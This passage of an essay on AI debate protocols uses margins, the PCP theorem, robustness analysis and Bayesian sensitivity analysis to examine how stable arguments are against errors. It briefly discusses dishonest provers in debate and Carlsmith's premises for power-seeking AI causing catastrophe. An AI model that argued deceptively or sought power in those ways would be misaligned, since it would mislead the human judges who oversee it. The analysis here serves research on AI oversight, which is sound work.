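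A margin doesn't always make a question easier. Take a long list of conditions, each of which holds if at least one of three statements is true. The question is whether all the conditions can hold together or every choice of true and false satisfies less than some share s of them. If s is 7/8, the second case never occurs, because a random choice satisfies 7/8 of the conditions on average, so anyone can answer correctly without reading the list. But Goldreich reports a theorem by Håstad that for any s above 7/8 the question is NP-hard, which means nobody knows an efficient method for it and most experts believe there is none.

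### How a gap lowers ρ

Suppose a claim is true if more than half of 100 studies are sound. If 51 are sound, a single error can reverse the conclusion, and ρ is 51. If the developers ask only about cases with at least 60 or at most 40 sound studies, reversing the conclusion takes at least ten errors, and ρ is at most 6.

The promise can lower ρ further if the debate uses it. Say the prover names 60 studies as sound and the claim is false. Under the promise, at most 40 studies are sound, so at least 20 of the 60 are not, and the probability of picking one of these at random is at least 1/3. Only errors that move the answers across the whole gap matter, so ρ is 60/20, or 3. Li and colleagues don't consider promises, but their soundness proof still works if the linear program includes only the sensitive blocks that cross the gap.

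| Sound studies out of 100 | Highest ρ, majority rule alone | Highest ρ, using the promise |
|---|---|---|
| At least 51, or at most 50 | 51 | 51 |
| At least 60, or at most 40 | 6 | 3 |
| At least 67, or at most 33 | 3.9 | 2.0 |
| At least 80, or at most 20 | 2.7 | 1.3 |

With a limit of 4, a margin of ten studies on each side is therefore enough only if the protocol uses the promise and the promise is true. If 45 studies are sound, a prover who names 60 as sound has lied about only 15, and the opponent's chance of finding a lie falls to one in four.

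### Margins in medicine

Medical researchers need margins when they compare a new drug with one that already works. If the two are equally good, the true difference is zero. That is the threshold for the question "Is the new drug worse?", so no trial, however large, can reliably answer it.

A *non-inferiority trial* instead tests whether the new drug is worse by a fixed margin or more. Researchers choose the margin before the trial, and declare the drug non-inferior if the confidence interval for the difference excludes a loss that large. Suppose an established treatment fails in 10% of patients and the margin is five percentage points. The researchers might plan for a 90% chance of declaring the new drug non-inferior if the drugs are equally good, and a 2.5% chance if it is worse by five points. If the true difference is between zero and five points, they promise neither result, so this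 is a gap problem. The trial needs about 760 patients in each group. Halving the margin would raise that to about 3,000.

The margin's effect on ρ is easy to calculate if we ignore chance and look only at the recorded outcomes. Suppose each group has 1,000 patients and 100 treatment failures. The claim that the new drug had no more failures than the old one has a ρ of 1,000, because changing any one of 1,000 outcomes (a success with the new drug or a failure with the old one) would make it false. The claim that the new drug had fewer than 50 extra failures has a ρ of 20. The fragility index describes a completed trial, whereas a non-inferiority margin builds in some distance from the threshold beforehand.

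*Equivalence tests* set a margin in both directions. Before approving a generic drug, regulators commonly require that it deliver between 80% and 125% as much of the drug to the bloodstream as the original does. The whole 90% confidence interval for this ratio must lie within those limits. A manufacturer can't pass by running a trial too small to detect a difference, because a small trial gives a wide interval.

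### A gap that costs nothing

In the obfuscated argument about RSA-2048, the prover claimed that none of q intervals contains a factor. An honest prover could argue in the same way that a number is prime, but every subclaim would have to hold, so ρ would be q. The Miller-Rabin test provides a much more stable argument that the number is prime.

One test of whether an odd number n is prime uses a *base* a between 1 and n − 1, and the odd number t that remains after dividing n − 1 by 2 as many times as possible. The base passes if a^t leaves a remainder of 1 or n − 1 when divided by n, or if repeated squaring gives a remainder of n − 1 before the exponent reaches n − 1. If n is prime, every base passes. Monier and Rabin proved independently in 1980 that if n is composite and greater than 9, at most a quarter of the bases pass. The share of bases that pass is never between a quarter and all,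 so the question "Do most bases pass?" has a wide margin without excluding any n.

For the prime 13, all 12 bases pass, and six would have to fail by mistake to remove the majority, so ρ is 2. For 15, only the bases 1 and 14 pass, and six of the other 12 would have to pass by mistake to create a majority, so ρ is again 2. The worst case is a composite number for which a quarter of the bases pass and three quarters fail. Errors in a quarter of all the bases would then produce a tie, so ρ is about 3.

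A 617-digit number n has far too many bases to list, but a random sample of 99 is enough. If n is composite, the chance that more than half of the sampled bases pass is below one in a million. The prover must not choose the sample, because the bases 1 and n − 1 always pass, and a dishonest prover might know others.

The argument also relies on a computer to do the arithmetic. If the prover had to defend a single base to a human judge one step at a time, all of about 2,000 squarings would have to be right. The argument would then be stable at the top level but very unstable at the next.

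### Rewriting a proof so that errors spread

For most proofs, no existing theorem supplies a gap. In 1992, computer scientists proved the *PCP theorem* (short for "probabilistically checkable proof"), which shows how to create one. Anyone with a proof that a computer can check in a reasonable time can rewrite it so that a verifier needs to read only a fixed number of symbols, at randomly chosen places. A correct proof always passes. If the claim is false, any attempted proof fails at least half the time. Dinur (2007) explains in *The PCP Theorem by Gap Amplification* that an ordinary proof of a false claim may contain only one error, while a rewritten proof of a false claim must contain errors in many places.

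Dinur's own proof of the theorem builds the gap gradually. Suppose a school wants to fit its exams into three time slots, and two exams that share a student need different slots. If there are a million such pairs and no valid timetable exists, the best attempt might break the rule for only one pair. A random check would then find the problem once in a million attempts. Dinur transforms the set of rules in three steps:

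1. She adds links between exams until the network is well connected. The new links impose no rule.
2. She makes every exam's entry record the slots of all the exams within a few links of it. The new rules compare entries at the two ends of short walks through the network, and check every original rule that both entries cover. Many walks pass near any broken pair, so the share of broken rules rises.
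3. The entries are now long, so she replaces each new rule with several smaller rules about short entries.

The first and third steps lower the share of broken rules somewhat, but with long enough walks, the second step raises it by more. Each round therefore at least doubles the share until it reaches a fixed level. About twenty rounds would raise a share of one in a million to that level, and repeating the checks then raises it to one half. If a valid timetable exists, it still satisfies every rule.

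The original argument needed all million rules to hold, so its ρ was a million. After the transformation, either all the rules hold or at least half are broken. A test that accepts the claim if at least three quarters of the rules hold gives the right answer in both cases, and its ρ is about 4. The transformation also makes the proof longer, because each round multiplies the length by a constant. Dinur reduces this growth by starting from an earlier construction that already has a fairly large gap. The final proof is then longer than the original only by a factor that grows with a power of the logarithm of the original's length.

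### Why the rewriting fails for human judgment

Not every unstable argument can become stable in this way, so debate still needs a stability condition. The PCP theorem only spreads inconsistencies between symbols in the proof, and a false report of a human judgment may be consistent with everything else in the proof.

Suppose an argument depends on 1,000 human judgments and the prover records one of them wrongly. A verifier can combine the recorded answers into new checks, such as whether a random half of the list contains an odd or even number of yes answers. The wrong answer would change the result of about half of these checks, which is the kind of gap the theorem creates. But to learn the correct result of a check, the verifier has to ask the human judge all of the roughly 500 questions in that half. For a calculation with known steps, the verifier can avoid this work by using the calculation's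 structure, but nobody has a description of human judgment that would permit the same shortcut.

The lower bound for black-box judgment rules out any cleverer rewriting that relies on questions alone. Cryptography has similar negative results. Chiesa and Liu (2020) proved that several kinds of probabilistic proofs are impossible when the computation consults certain natural oracles. *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM do not Exist* (Barbara, Chiesa and Guan, 2025) proves the limit on single-prover proofs for computations that query a random function. Human answers are far from random, so these results leave open whether some regularity in those answers could help.

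Chen and colleagues suggest a simpler way to add redundancy, by rephrasing each question or asking several people and taking the majority answer. Majority votes protect individual answers against scattered mistakes, but they don't lower the ρ of an argument in which every answer must be right.

The PCP theorem, like a Lean proof, can still help with the parts of an argument that a computer can check, such as a long statistical calculation.

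### Cases inside the zone

The obvious drawback of a margin is that some real cases fall inside it. Someone has to take the seat in the Pennsylvania House, even if the candidates were only 30 votes apart. But a margin doesn't forbid other methods, so officials can still count every ballot. Developers can also leave such questions out of training if they can recognise them, though Goldreich notes that it can be hard to determine whether a promise holds. Debaters who disagree about how many of 100 studies are sound may, for the same reasons, disagree about whether the count falls inside the margin.

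A claim can clearly hold while some of its subclaims fall inside their own zones. For example, some of the studies behind it may be neither clearly sound nor clearly unsound. Even and colleagues describe a method that tolerates such subclaims. It looks for a solution to a set of logical conditions by fixing one variable at a time. At each step, the question is which of two simpler versions has a solution. This question has a definite answer only if exactly one version does. If both do, an arbitrary answer still leads to a solution.

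Unclear subclaims are a bigger problem in a debate, because the opponent may pick the one subclaim for which nobody can produce good evidence either way. The prover can avoid this problem if it has more clear evidence than it needs. Suppose 70 studies are clearly sound, 20 clearly unsound and 10 unclear. The prover can mark all the unclear studies as unsound and still have a majority with a ρ of 70/20, or 3.5. In the protocol of Li and colleagues, the opponent picks only from the 70, so the prover never has to defend an unclear study.

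### A new threshold at the border

Adding "unclear" as a third answer seems to replace one knife-edge with two. If 60 sound studies require a yes and 59 require "unclear", a single study can again change the right answer. A promise problem avoids this, because it accepts both yes and no at 59. With three answers, the developers can get the same effect by letting the ranges overlap:

- "Yes" is acceptable if at least 50 of the 100 studies are sound.
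- "No" is acceptable if at most 50 are sound.
- "Unclear" is acceptable if between 30 and 70 are sound.

However many studies are sound, at least one acceptable answer is ten or more studies away from the edge of its range. The hardest cases are counts of 40 and 60 sound studies, where the best choice has a ρ of about 5.5. A bare majority can require a ρ of 51. The published debate protocols would need a way to reward the third answer, "unclear". If the reward were the same as for a correct "yes", the prover might answer "unclear" whenever the rules allowed.

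### Who chooses the margin

People can also disagree about how wide the zone should be. In the SPORTIF V trial, researchers compared a new blood thinner, ximelagatran, with warfarin in patients with an irregular heartbeat. They set a margin of two percentage points a year for strokes and other clots because they expected a rate of about 3% with warfarin. The actual rates were 1.2% with warfarin and 1.6% with ximelagatran. The new drug met the margin, but a drug with more than twice warfarin's rate could have met it too. Reviewers at the US Food and Drug Administration objected that the margin was too generous. Liver damage was another major concern when the agency declined to approve the drug in 2004.

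People disagree about how much harm is acceptable with or without a margin, but a margin at least makes them state their view as a number. Setting that number in advance prevents anyone from fitting it to the results, though SPORTIF V shows that it can still be wrong. A margin defined relative to the rate in the comparison group would have shrunk when warfarin did better than expected. In a debate, the designers should set the margin before either debater sees the evidence, because a prover who could choose it would choose one that suits its answer.

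### When the exact answer matters

A margin can also replace the question people cared about with an easier one. If regulators compare each new drug with its predecessor and approve it despite being slightly worse, small losses can accumulate. After five drugs, each two percentage points worse than the one before, the latest is ten points worse than the original, though each was non-inferior to its predecessor. Comparing every new drug with the best existing treatment limits this drift.

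The problem is harder for software. Sampling can easily settle whether a program computes at least 99% of bills correctly or at most 90%. But no margin on the share of correct bills can rule out a fault that affects only rare inputs. A program that passes may still overcharge every customer in one small country, and an attacker will look for the rare input that fails.

For many decisions, though, the question with a margin is better. A doctor choosing between two drugs needs to know whether the difference is large enough to matter to a patient, and it matters little whether the difference is slightly above or below zero. When the exact answer does matter, the prover has to find an argument that has its own gap, as the Miller-Rabin test does for primes, or use a method that doesn't need a gap, such as formal proof.

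## Converging lines of evidence in science

Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect ρ to be small wherever many pieces of uncertain evidence together determine the truth, as in empirical science and legal arguments. They support this with a calculation about a hypothetical two-thirds majority of drug studies. Philosophers of science have studied many real cases under the name *robustness analysis*, which means checking whether researchers get the same result in different ways.

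### Repeating, measuring differently and modelling differently

In a *replication*, researchers repeat a study with the same method. This guards against chance and carelessness, but not against a fault in the method itself. Schupbach (2018), in *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning*, mentions the mesosome, a bag-shaped structure that biologists saw in early electron microscope images of bacteria. Anyone who prepared samples the same way could see it again. When researchers tried other ways of preparing samples, they found that the original preparation was creating the mesosomes.

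Using several kinds of measurement can expose a fault that replication would repeat. Agreement between models differs from both because it involves no new observation. An ecologist or climate scientist derives the same result from several sets of equations that each simplify the world differently.

A prover could present any of these as a vote. If 13 repetitions, measurements or models all agree, a majority rule gives a ρ of 13/7, or about 1.9. Whether the vote is a good guide to the truth depends on the kind of agreement.

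### Perrin and the unlikely coincidence

The best-known case of agreement between measurements concerns Avogadro's number, the number of molecules in a fixed amount of a substance, such as 18 grams of water. In *Les Atomes* (1913), the French physicist Jean Perrin listed thirteen ways of finding it.

One of Perrin's methods used tiny grains of resin in water. The density of air halves with about every 5.5 kilometres of altitude. If the same kind of molecular motion keeps the grains from settling, they should thin out in the same way, but over a shorter distance because they are heavier. Perrin counted them under a microscope and found that their number halved about every 0.03 millimetres. Each grain's weight in water was therefore nearly 200 million times the weight of an air molecule. He could work out a grain's weight, which gave him the weight of a molecule and hence Avogadro's number.

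Other methods relied on quite different physics, such as how strongly air scatters sunlight or how much helium radium gives off.

| Method | Perrin's value (× 10²³) |
|---|---|
| Viscosity of gases | 6.2 |
| Thinning out of grains with height | 6.83 |
| Random movement of grains | 6.88 |
| Cloudiness of a fluid near its critical point | 7.5 |
| Blue of the sky | 6.0 |
| Spectrum of a hot body | 6.4 |
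| Helium from radium | 6.4 |
| *Modern value* | *6.02* |

All thirteen values lie between 6.0 and 7.5. The argument that this agreement supports the result goes as follows:

1. Several methods give the same result.
2. The methods have no source of error in common.
3. If the result were wrong, each method would therefore have gone wrong for its own reason.
4. Separate errors would be unlikely to lead to the same wrong result.
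5. If the result is right, the agreement is what we would expect.
6. So the result is probably right, unless it was very implausible to begin with.

The philosopher William Wimsatt gave a simple formula for this in *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination* (1981). If n methods each have an independent probability p of misleading us, the probability that they all do is pⁿ. Four such methods that each mislead us 20% of the time would all do so together only 0.16% of the time. Agreement on a number is even less likely to occur by chance. Suppose errors could have put each of Perrin's values anywhere within a factor of ten, with equal probability on a logarithmic scale. Thirteen independent values would then fall as close together as his did less than once in 100 billion attempts.

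Perrin's methods shared some sources of error. Four used grains in a liquid, and all four calculations needed the size of the grains. Their results were 8% to 15% too high. Whatever the cause, the agreement among these four is less impressive than their agreement with the value calculated from the colour of the sky. Eleven of the thirteen values are above the modern one, and the median is about 8% too high. Together, the values are excellent evidence that molecules exist and of roughly how much they weigh, but much weaker evidence about the second digit of Avogadro's number.

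### When all the models are false

The no-coincidence argument is harder to apply to models, because scientists often know that every model is wrong in some respect. In *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology*, Levins (1966) explained why biologists use such models anyway. A faithful model of several interacting species might need a hundred equations and hundreds of measurements, some of which would take a lifetime. So biologists simplify, but then they can't be sure whether a result comes from the biology or the simplifications.

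Levins proposed studying the same problem with several models that share a biological assumption but make different simplifications. If the models lead to similar results, he wrote, "our truth is the intersection of independent lies." According to *Socio-ecological webs and sites of sociality*, the phrase echoes old advice to left-wing readers of mainstream newspapers.

One of his examples is the claim that species in an uncertain environment evolve to live in a wider range of conditions. He derived it from a model with two distinct habitats and from another in which conditions vary continuously. Both models ignored genetics, so he added a third with a simple genetic system, and the result still held. By contrast, the claim that a high growth rate leads to a smaller average population followed from some standard equations, but adding outside predators could reverse it.

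Orzack and Sober (1993), in *A Critical Assessment of Levins's The Strategy of Model Building*, objected that models that share an assumption are not independent, so if one gives a certain result, the next is more likely to give it too. They also objected that agreement guarantees a true result only if at least one of the models is true. If all of them are false, or nobody knows whether any is true, a result that follows from every model may still be false.

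In a debate, this would be an objection to the aggregator, which a low ρ does not answer.

Levins replied in *A Response to Orzack and Sober* (1993) that calling a whole model false misses the point, because a model is usually partly true and partly false. Several models may share a core C, make different simplifications V₁, V₂ and so on, and all imply the same result R. If C implies R when combined with each admissible alternative, then C implies R by itself. If the models don't cover every alternative, this isn't a proof, but confidence that C implies R can grow as they cover more. Observation is still needed to choose the core and to test what follows from it.

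Weisberg (2005), in *Robustness Analysis*, worked out the reply with the standard predator-prey equations. In the simplest version, the average number of predators is r/a and the average number of prey is m/(ab), where r is the prey's growth rate, m is the predators' death rate, a measures how easily predators catch prey, and b measures how many young they produce from each catch. A pesticide that kills both species lowers r and raises m, so the average number of predators falls and the average number of prey rises. The same shift in favour of the prey occurs in models where the prey compete for limited food, and in models where there is a limit to how much each predator can eat. The simplest model also predicts that the populations will rise and fall forever, but this no longer holds once the prey's food is limited.

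Weisberg's "robust theorem" is therefore conditional. Other things being equal, if prey growth mostly controls the number of predators, and the predator death rate mostly controls the number of prey, then a general pesticide favours the prey. Agreement between the models helps researchers identify this statement. Their confidence that it applies to real animals comes from earlier successes in describing populations with such equations, and they still have to establish that a particular population meets the condition.

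I find this reply convincing for conditional statements, but accepting it means giving up the idea that agreement among models can establish a fact about the world. Philosophers still disagree about how much support such agreement provides. Lehtinen, for example, thinks it can strengthen indirect links between a result and the data without making the result highly probable.

### When more varied evidence confirms less

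Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann showed in *Bayesian Epistemology* (2003) that varied evidence does not always support a conclusion more than an equal amount of similar evidence. A simple version of their model concerns test kits for contaminated water. The water has a 50% chance of being contaminated before any test. A kit has a 20% chance of working, and a working kit is always right. A broken kit gives a "contaminated" result at random 10% of the time, whether or not the water is contaminated.

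Two positive results raise the probability of contamination to 92% if they come from separate kits and to 96% if they come from the same kit. A broken kit would give two positive results only 1% of the time, so two positives from the same kit are good evidence that it works.

The result depends on how kits fail. Claveau (2013), in *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, showed that varied evidence regains its advantage if unreliable sources have a fixed bias instead of answering at random. Suppose one in ten broken kits always reads "contaminated" and the other broken kits never do. A second positive result from the same kit then leaves the probability of contamination at 78%, while positive results from two separate kits still raise it to 92%.

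This supports using replication to guard against random errors and different methods to guard against systematic ones, but it does not show that more varied evidence is always stronger. Claveau and Grenier, in *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, found that more varied evidence can confirm a hypothesis less than less varied evidence does, however likely the sources are to be unreliable. Claveau also found that gradually making sources more independent can weaken the support they give. That result is less secure because Landes (2020), in *The variety of evidence thesis and its independence of degrees of independence*, found inconsistencies in the measure of independence it uses.

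These models mostly measure how much support agreement gives. The philosopher Jacob Stegenga pointed out in *Robustness, Discordance, and Relevance* (2009) that different kinds of evidence often disagree, as they do about how influenza spreads, and that scientists have no generally accepted way to combine conflicting evidence. Such disagreement also weakens the no-coincidence argument, since agreement is unsurprising if someone, such as a prover in a debate, has left out the methods that disagreed.

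### Ruling out rival explanations

Schupbach thinks the search for independent methods has misled philosophers. In 1827, the botanist Robert Brown saw pollen grains jiggling in water. He tried other kinds of pollen, and then powdered minerals, and they all moved. Later researchers varied the liquid, the container and the lighting. These experiments were far from independent, because most differed in only one respect, so a fault in one would have been a good reason to distrust the next. Together they were still persuasive, and Perrin used them to argue that the motion comes from within the liquid.

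According to Schupbach, a new method adds useful variety if the favoured explanation leads us to expect the same result again, while a rival that earlier evidence had not ruled out leads us to expect that the result will not appear. For example, Brownian motion in mineral particles ruled out a vital force as the cause because minerals are not alive, which a test on another kind of pollen could not have done.

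A calculation with invented numbers shows the difference. Suppose that before Brown tried minerals, molecular motion had a probability of 40%, a vital force 50%, and all other explanations together 10%. Suppose also that under those other explanations, each new experiment had an even chance of showing the motion. If another pollen moves, which both molecular motion and a vital force predict, the probability of molecular motion rises only from 40% to 42%. If a mineral moves instead, which a vital force practically excludes, the probability rises from 40% to 89%. In general, the more plausible the rival was before the experiment, the more the favoured explanation gains when the rival fails.

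This also explains why Levins's third model was useful, since it ruled out the possibility that his result depended on ignoring genetics. Harris (2025), in *Robustness Reexamined*, argues that Schupbach's account has limits when applied to models. One difficulty is that removing an unrealistic assumption can show that a result doesn't depend on it, but not that the remaining assumptions are true.

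Schupbach's account suggests an aggregator other than majority vote. A conclusion stands if, for every rival explanation, at least one sound piece of evidence rules it out. This is the Tribes rule again, with one group of evidence for each rival. Its ρ is at most the number of rivals.

### Smoking and lung cancer

The conclusion that smoking causes lung cancer is about as secure as any in medicine. It rests on several kinds of evidence:

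- **Comparisons of patients.** In 1950, Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill compared hospital patients in London. Only 2 of 649 men with lung cancer were non-smokers, against 27 of 649 men with other diseases.
- **Prospective studies.** In 1951, Doll and Hill asked British doctors about their smoking and then waited. By 1956, the death rate from lung cancer was more than 20 times as high among heavy smokers as among non-smokers.
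- **Twins.** A Nordic study from 2017 looked at identical twins of whom only one had smoked. The smoker had about five times the risk, though the number of cases was small.
- **Quitting.** Richard Peto and colleagues estimated in 2000 that British men who kept smoking had a 16% risk of lung cancer by the age of 75. For those who stopped at around 40, it was 3%.
- **National trends.** Lung cancer became common among men a few decades after they took up cigarettes, and later the same happened among women.
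- **DNA damage.** In 1996, researchers found that a substance the body makes from a chemical in smoke damages a cancer-preventing gene at the same places where lung tumours often have mutations.

The statistician Ronald Fisher proposed in the 1950s that a gene might cause both smoking and lung cancer. Jerome Cornfield and colleagues answered in 1959 with a calculation. Suppose the gene multiplies the risk of cancer by k, and that a fraction p₁ of smokers and a smaller fraction p₀ of non-smokers have it. If smoking itself is harmless, the risk of smokers relative to non-smokers is

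(1 + (k − 1)·p₁) / (1 + (k − 1)·p₀),

which is less than p₁/p₀ and no greater than k. To explain a ninefold risk, the gene would have to multiply the risk at least nine times and be more than nine times as common among smokers. Nobody knew of such a gene.

The next table lists four rival explanations and shows which of the six kinds of evidence count against each. It simplifies a long debate, and one could assign some of the evidence differently.

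| Rival explanation | Evidence against it |
|---|---|
| People with cancer exaggerate how much they smoked | Prospective studies |
| Early cancer makes people want to smoke | Prospective studies, national trends |
| Smokers live in more polluted places | Prospective studies, comparisons of patients |
| A gene causes both smoking and cancer | Twins, quitting, national trends, DNA damage |

One of these rivals would become plausible again only if errors affected either the prospective studies or all four kinds of evidence against the gene. These two sets of evidence do not overlap, so ρ is 2. Each entry also stands for many separate studies. The US Surgeon General's report of 1964 already drew on seven prospective studies, so a fault in the prospective evidence would have to affect all seven and be large enough to create roughly a tenfold difference in risk.

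A majority vote of the six kinds of evidence also has a ρ of 2, because at least four must hold and all six do. But the two rules are sensitive to different errors. If only the prospective studies were wrong, the majority would still hold, five to one, but nothing would rule out exaggeration by patients. The majority would fail if the patient comparisons, the twin study and the evidence on quitting were all wrong, though the remaining evidence would still count against every rival explanation.

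When findings didn't fit, researchers also looked for explanations and collected more data rather than counting those findings as votes for the other side. In Doll and Hill's first study, 62% of the smokers with lung cancer said they inhaled, compared with 67% of the other smokers, a difference Fisher emphasized. Early attempts to give animals lung cancer by making them inhale smoke mostly failed. Researchers considered explanations such as unreliable answers about inhaling and the way rodents' noses filter smoke. A majority vote is a better model of replication, where the studies provide roughly the same kind of evidence, although even there reviewers usually give larger studies more weight.

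The smoking case supports the expectation that well-established science has arguments with a low ρ, if the list of rival explanations is complete. Adding that assumption as a subclaim raises ρ from 2 to 3. A judge has some reason to accept the assumption here, because Fisher and a wealthy tobacco industry spent years looking for other explanations. When an AI system reports a new finding, nobody has had time to look for rival explanations, and the debaters may not think of the one that matters.

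## Sensitivity analysis of probabilistic models

The definition of ρ covers only subclaims that are either true or false. In many arguments, claims have probabilities instead, as in the calculations about Brownian motion and contaminated water. For such arguments, people use *sensitivity analysis*, which measures how much a model's conclusion changes when its input probabilities change.

Probabilistic models are often *Bayesian networks*, diagrams in which arrows run from each variable to the ones it directly affects. Each variable has a table of probabilities that depend on the values of the variables with arrows pointing to it. The entries in these tables are the model's *parameters*, and a *query* is any probability someone computes from them, such as the probability that water is contaminated if a test is positive.

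### How much one probability matters

Suppose a test is positive for 90% of contaminated samples and 10% of clean ones. If θ is the probability of contamination before the test, the probability after a positive result is

P = 0.9θ / (0.9θ + 0.1(1 − θ)) = 0.9θ / (0.8θ + 0.1).

Renooij and van der Gaag (2012) explain in *Evidence-invariant Sensitivity Bounds* that the probability a Bayesian network gives for any query can be written as a fraction whose numerator and denominator are both linear in any one parameter θ, as long as the other probabilities that must sum to one with θ keep their proportions to each other. The numerator is the probability of the conclusion and the evidence together, and the denominator is the probability of the evidence.

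This form limits how steeply the query can change:

|dP/dθ| ≤ P(1 − P) / (θ(1 − θ)).

When θ is 50%, P is 90% and the bound is 0.09/0.25 = 0.36, so one more percentage point in θ adds about a third of a point to P. When θ is 1%, P is only 8.3% and the bound is 7.7. Raising θ to 2% nearly doubles P, to 15.5%. In this example the slope equals the bound, but in other models it can be much lower. A parameter of 50% cannot have a slope above 1, so a modeller looking for sensitive parameters can start with those close to 0 or 1.

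The limit is tighter if there is no evidence about the parameter's variable or anything that depends on it. The query is then linear in the parameter, with a slope of at most 1.

A slope describes the effect of only very small changes in a parameter. *Exploiting Evidence-dependent Sensitivity Bounds* (2012) points out that a parameter with a low slope can still have a large effect when it changes by more. In the water example, if the slope stayed at 0.36, lowering θ from 50% to 1% would reduce P from 90% to about 72%, but it actually reduces P to 8.3%.

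Renooij and van der Gaag also discuss the *admissible deviation*, which is how far a parameter can move before the most likely answer changes. Here, θ can fall from 50% to 10% before contamination stops being the more likely answer. This measure is more relevant to debate, where the outcome must be a yes or a no.

### One bound for every query

Chan and Darwiche (2012), in *Sensitivity Analysis in Bayesian Networks*, measure how much a change disturbs the whole model. For every complete state of the world ω that the model allows, they compare its probability before the change, pr(ω), with its probability afterwards, Pr(ω):

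D = ln max (pr(ω)/Pr(ω)) − ln min (pr(ω)/Pr(ω)).

If this distance is d, the log-odds of any query, given any evidence, change by at most d, so the odds change by a factor of at most e^d. When only one table changes and its variable has two values, d is the largest change in log-odds among the table's entries.

For example, moving a parameter from 50% to 60% multiplies its odds by 1.5. A query whose probability was 90%, or odds of 9 to 1, must then have odds between 6 to 1 and 13.5 to 1, or a probability between 86% and 93%.

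Chan and Darwiche apply the distance to a model of a fire alarm. When there is smoke and people are leaving the building, the model gives a 2.87% probability that someone has tampered with the alarm. Suppose the model's designers think this should be at most 1%. They can achieve that by changing several entries in the alarm's probability table together, but not by changing any single entry. Someone who tested only single changes could therefore wrongly conclude that the table is irrelevant.

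If the target is only 2.5%, changing one entry is enough, but it has to fall from 85% to 67.7%, a distance of 0.995. Spreading the change over the whole table reaches the same target with a distance of 0.445, which puts a tighter limit on how much every other query can change. The dishonest estimator did something similar when it spread its denial over ten small doubts.

### Changing several probabilities at once

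Most sensitivity analyses of Bayesian networks change one parameter at a time. *Global Sensitivity Analysis of Uncertain Parameters in Bayesian Networks* (Ballester-Ripoll and Leonelli, 2024) shows how this can mislead, using an example with two medical tests. The slopes for the probabilities that each test is positive are only 0.015 and 0.060, but the probability of disease rises steeply when both increase. *Making Sensitivity Analysis Computationally Efficient* (2013) notes that when several parameters vary, the formula for a query also contains their products. One-at-a-time analysis can't detect the effect of these products.

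Ballester-Ripoll and Leonelli recommend *Sobol indices*, which treat all the uncertain parameters as random and divide the variance of the query f among them. Each parameter θᵢ has two indices:

- The *first-order index* is Var(E[f | θᵢ]) / Var(f), the share of the variance that remains after averaging over all the other parameters.
- The *total index* is E[Var(f | all parameters except θᵢ)] / Var(f), which also includes the parameter's interactions with the others.

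Suppose f is the product of two parameters, each equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Each has a first-order index of 3/7 and a total index of 4/7. The two first-order indices add up to 6/7, and the remaining 1/7 comes from the interaction.

Sobol indices require a probability distribution for every parameter and assume that the parameters vary independently. They also describe variance rather than the worst case, and a rare combination of errors that reverses the conclusion may contribute very little to the variance.

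Interval methods look for the worst case. A *credal network* gives each parameter a set of possible values, often a range, and the task is to find the lowest and highest probability that a query can have. Mauá, de Campos and colleagues (2013) proved in *On the Complexity of Strong and Epistemic Credal Networks* that finding these bounds is NP-hard even for tree-shaped networks whose variables have only three values, under the usual assumption about independence. *Towards conservative inference in credal networks using belief functions* (2025) approximates the bounds by passing intervals along a chain of variables and widening them slightly where necessary.

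A modeller can't tell from the resulting range which values inside it are plausible, or which parameter is most worth checking. The usual assumption also preserves the independence relations in the diagram, whereas ρ allows the subclaims' errors to depend on each other in any way.

### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, estimated the probability that AI systems seeking power would cause an existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, by 2070. He gave each premise a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones hold:

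1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that have advanced abilities, make plans and understand the value of power (65%).
2. There are strong incentives to build them (80%).
3. It is much harder to build such systems so that they don't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but still look attractive to use (40%).
4. Some of the systems in use seek power in ways that cause more than a trillion dollars of damage (65%).
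5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power (40%).
6. That loss is an existential catastrophe (95%).

The product is 5.1%, which Carlsmith rounded to 5%. He raised his estimate to more than 10% in May 2022, so the original figures are only an example here.

Suppose each probability might be wrong by ten percentage points in either direction, with the last capped at 100%. The estimate then looks much more stable under some methods than others.

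| Change to the premises | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| One premise at a time | 3.9% to 6.4% |
| All at once, varying independently | average 5.0%, standard deviation 1.3 points |
| All at once, in any combination | 1.6% to 12.7% |

The two premises at 40% have the greatest effect. Raising either to 50% multiplies the result by 1.25, and no other single change raises it as much. Changing one premise at a time therefore covers less than a quarter of the full range. The second row assumes that each premise is equally likely to have any value in its range. The Sobol indices under this assumption show that the two premises at 40% account for about 63% of the variance on their own, and interactions for only about 2%.

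The same person chose all six probabilities, and someone who is generally too optimistic about AI may set most of them too low. Varying the probabilities independently can understate the effect of this shared bias, because values that are too high will often offset values that are too low. Carlsmith's own low and high estimates for the premises gave results between about 1% and 40%. Drawing the values at random narrowed this range a bit, but he noted that this method missed some kinds of correlation. His 2022 revision changed the result by more than a ten-point change to any one premise could, though it fits within the range for changing all six together.

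### The objection to multiplying stages

Some critics think that this method produces numbers that are too low, an error that Eliezer Yudkowsky named the *multiple stage fallacy*. Nate Soares, in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, called 5% "much too low". Carlsmith himself lists three ways in which multiplying stages can mislead:

- People may not fully imagine that the earlier premises have come true. For example, premise 5 concerns a world in which AI systems have already caused a trillion dollars of damage despite everyone's efforts, and a reader who doesn't picture that world may give it too low a probability.
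- People hesitate to give any premise a very high probability, so adding premises lowers the result. Three premises at 80% give 51%, six give 26%, and twelve give 7%.
- The conclusion may be true even if one of the premises is false.

The first two problems come from the numbers people choose, not from multiplying them. Carlsmith replies that a direct forecast, or an argument with very few premises, can hide how many things have to happen. He also restates the argument with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, which again gives about 5%. The agreement is weak evidence against bias because he deliberately made the versions match and was already used to thinking in six premises. He accepts the third problem, treats his product as a lower bound, and would add a percentage point or two for other routes to catastrophe.

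Splitting a claim into several events, any one of which is enough to make it true, can lead people to overestimate its probability. *disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage*, a forum post, raises this possibility. Six independent routes to disaster at 20% each give a 74% chance of at least one. If people hesitate to give any route a very low probability, a long list of routes will make disaster look too likely.

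### How accurate are the probabilities that models give?

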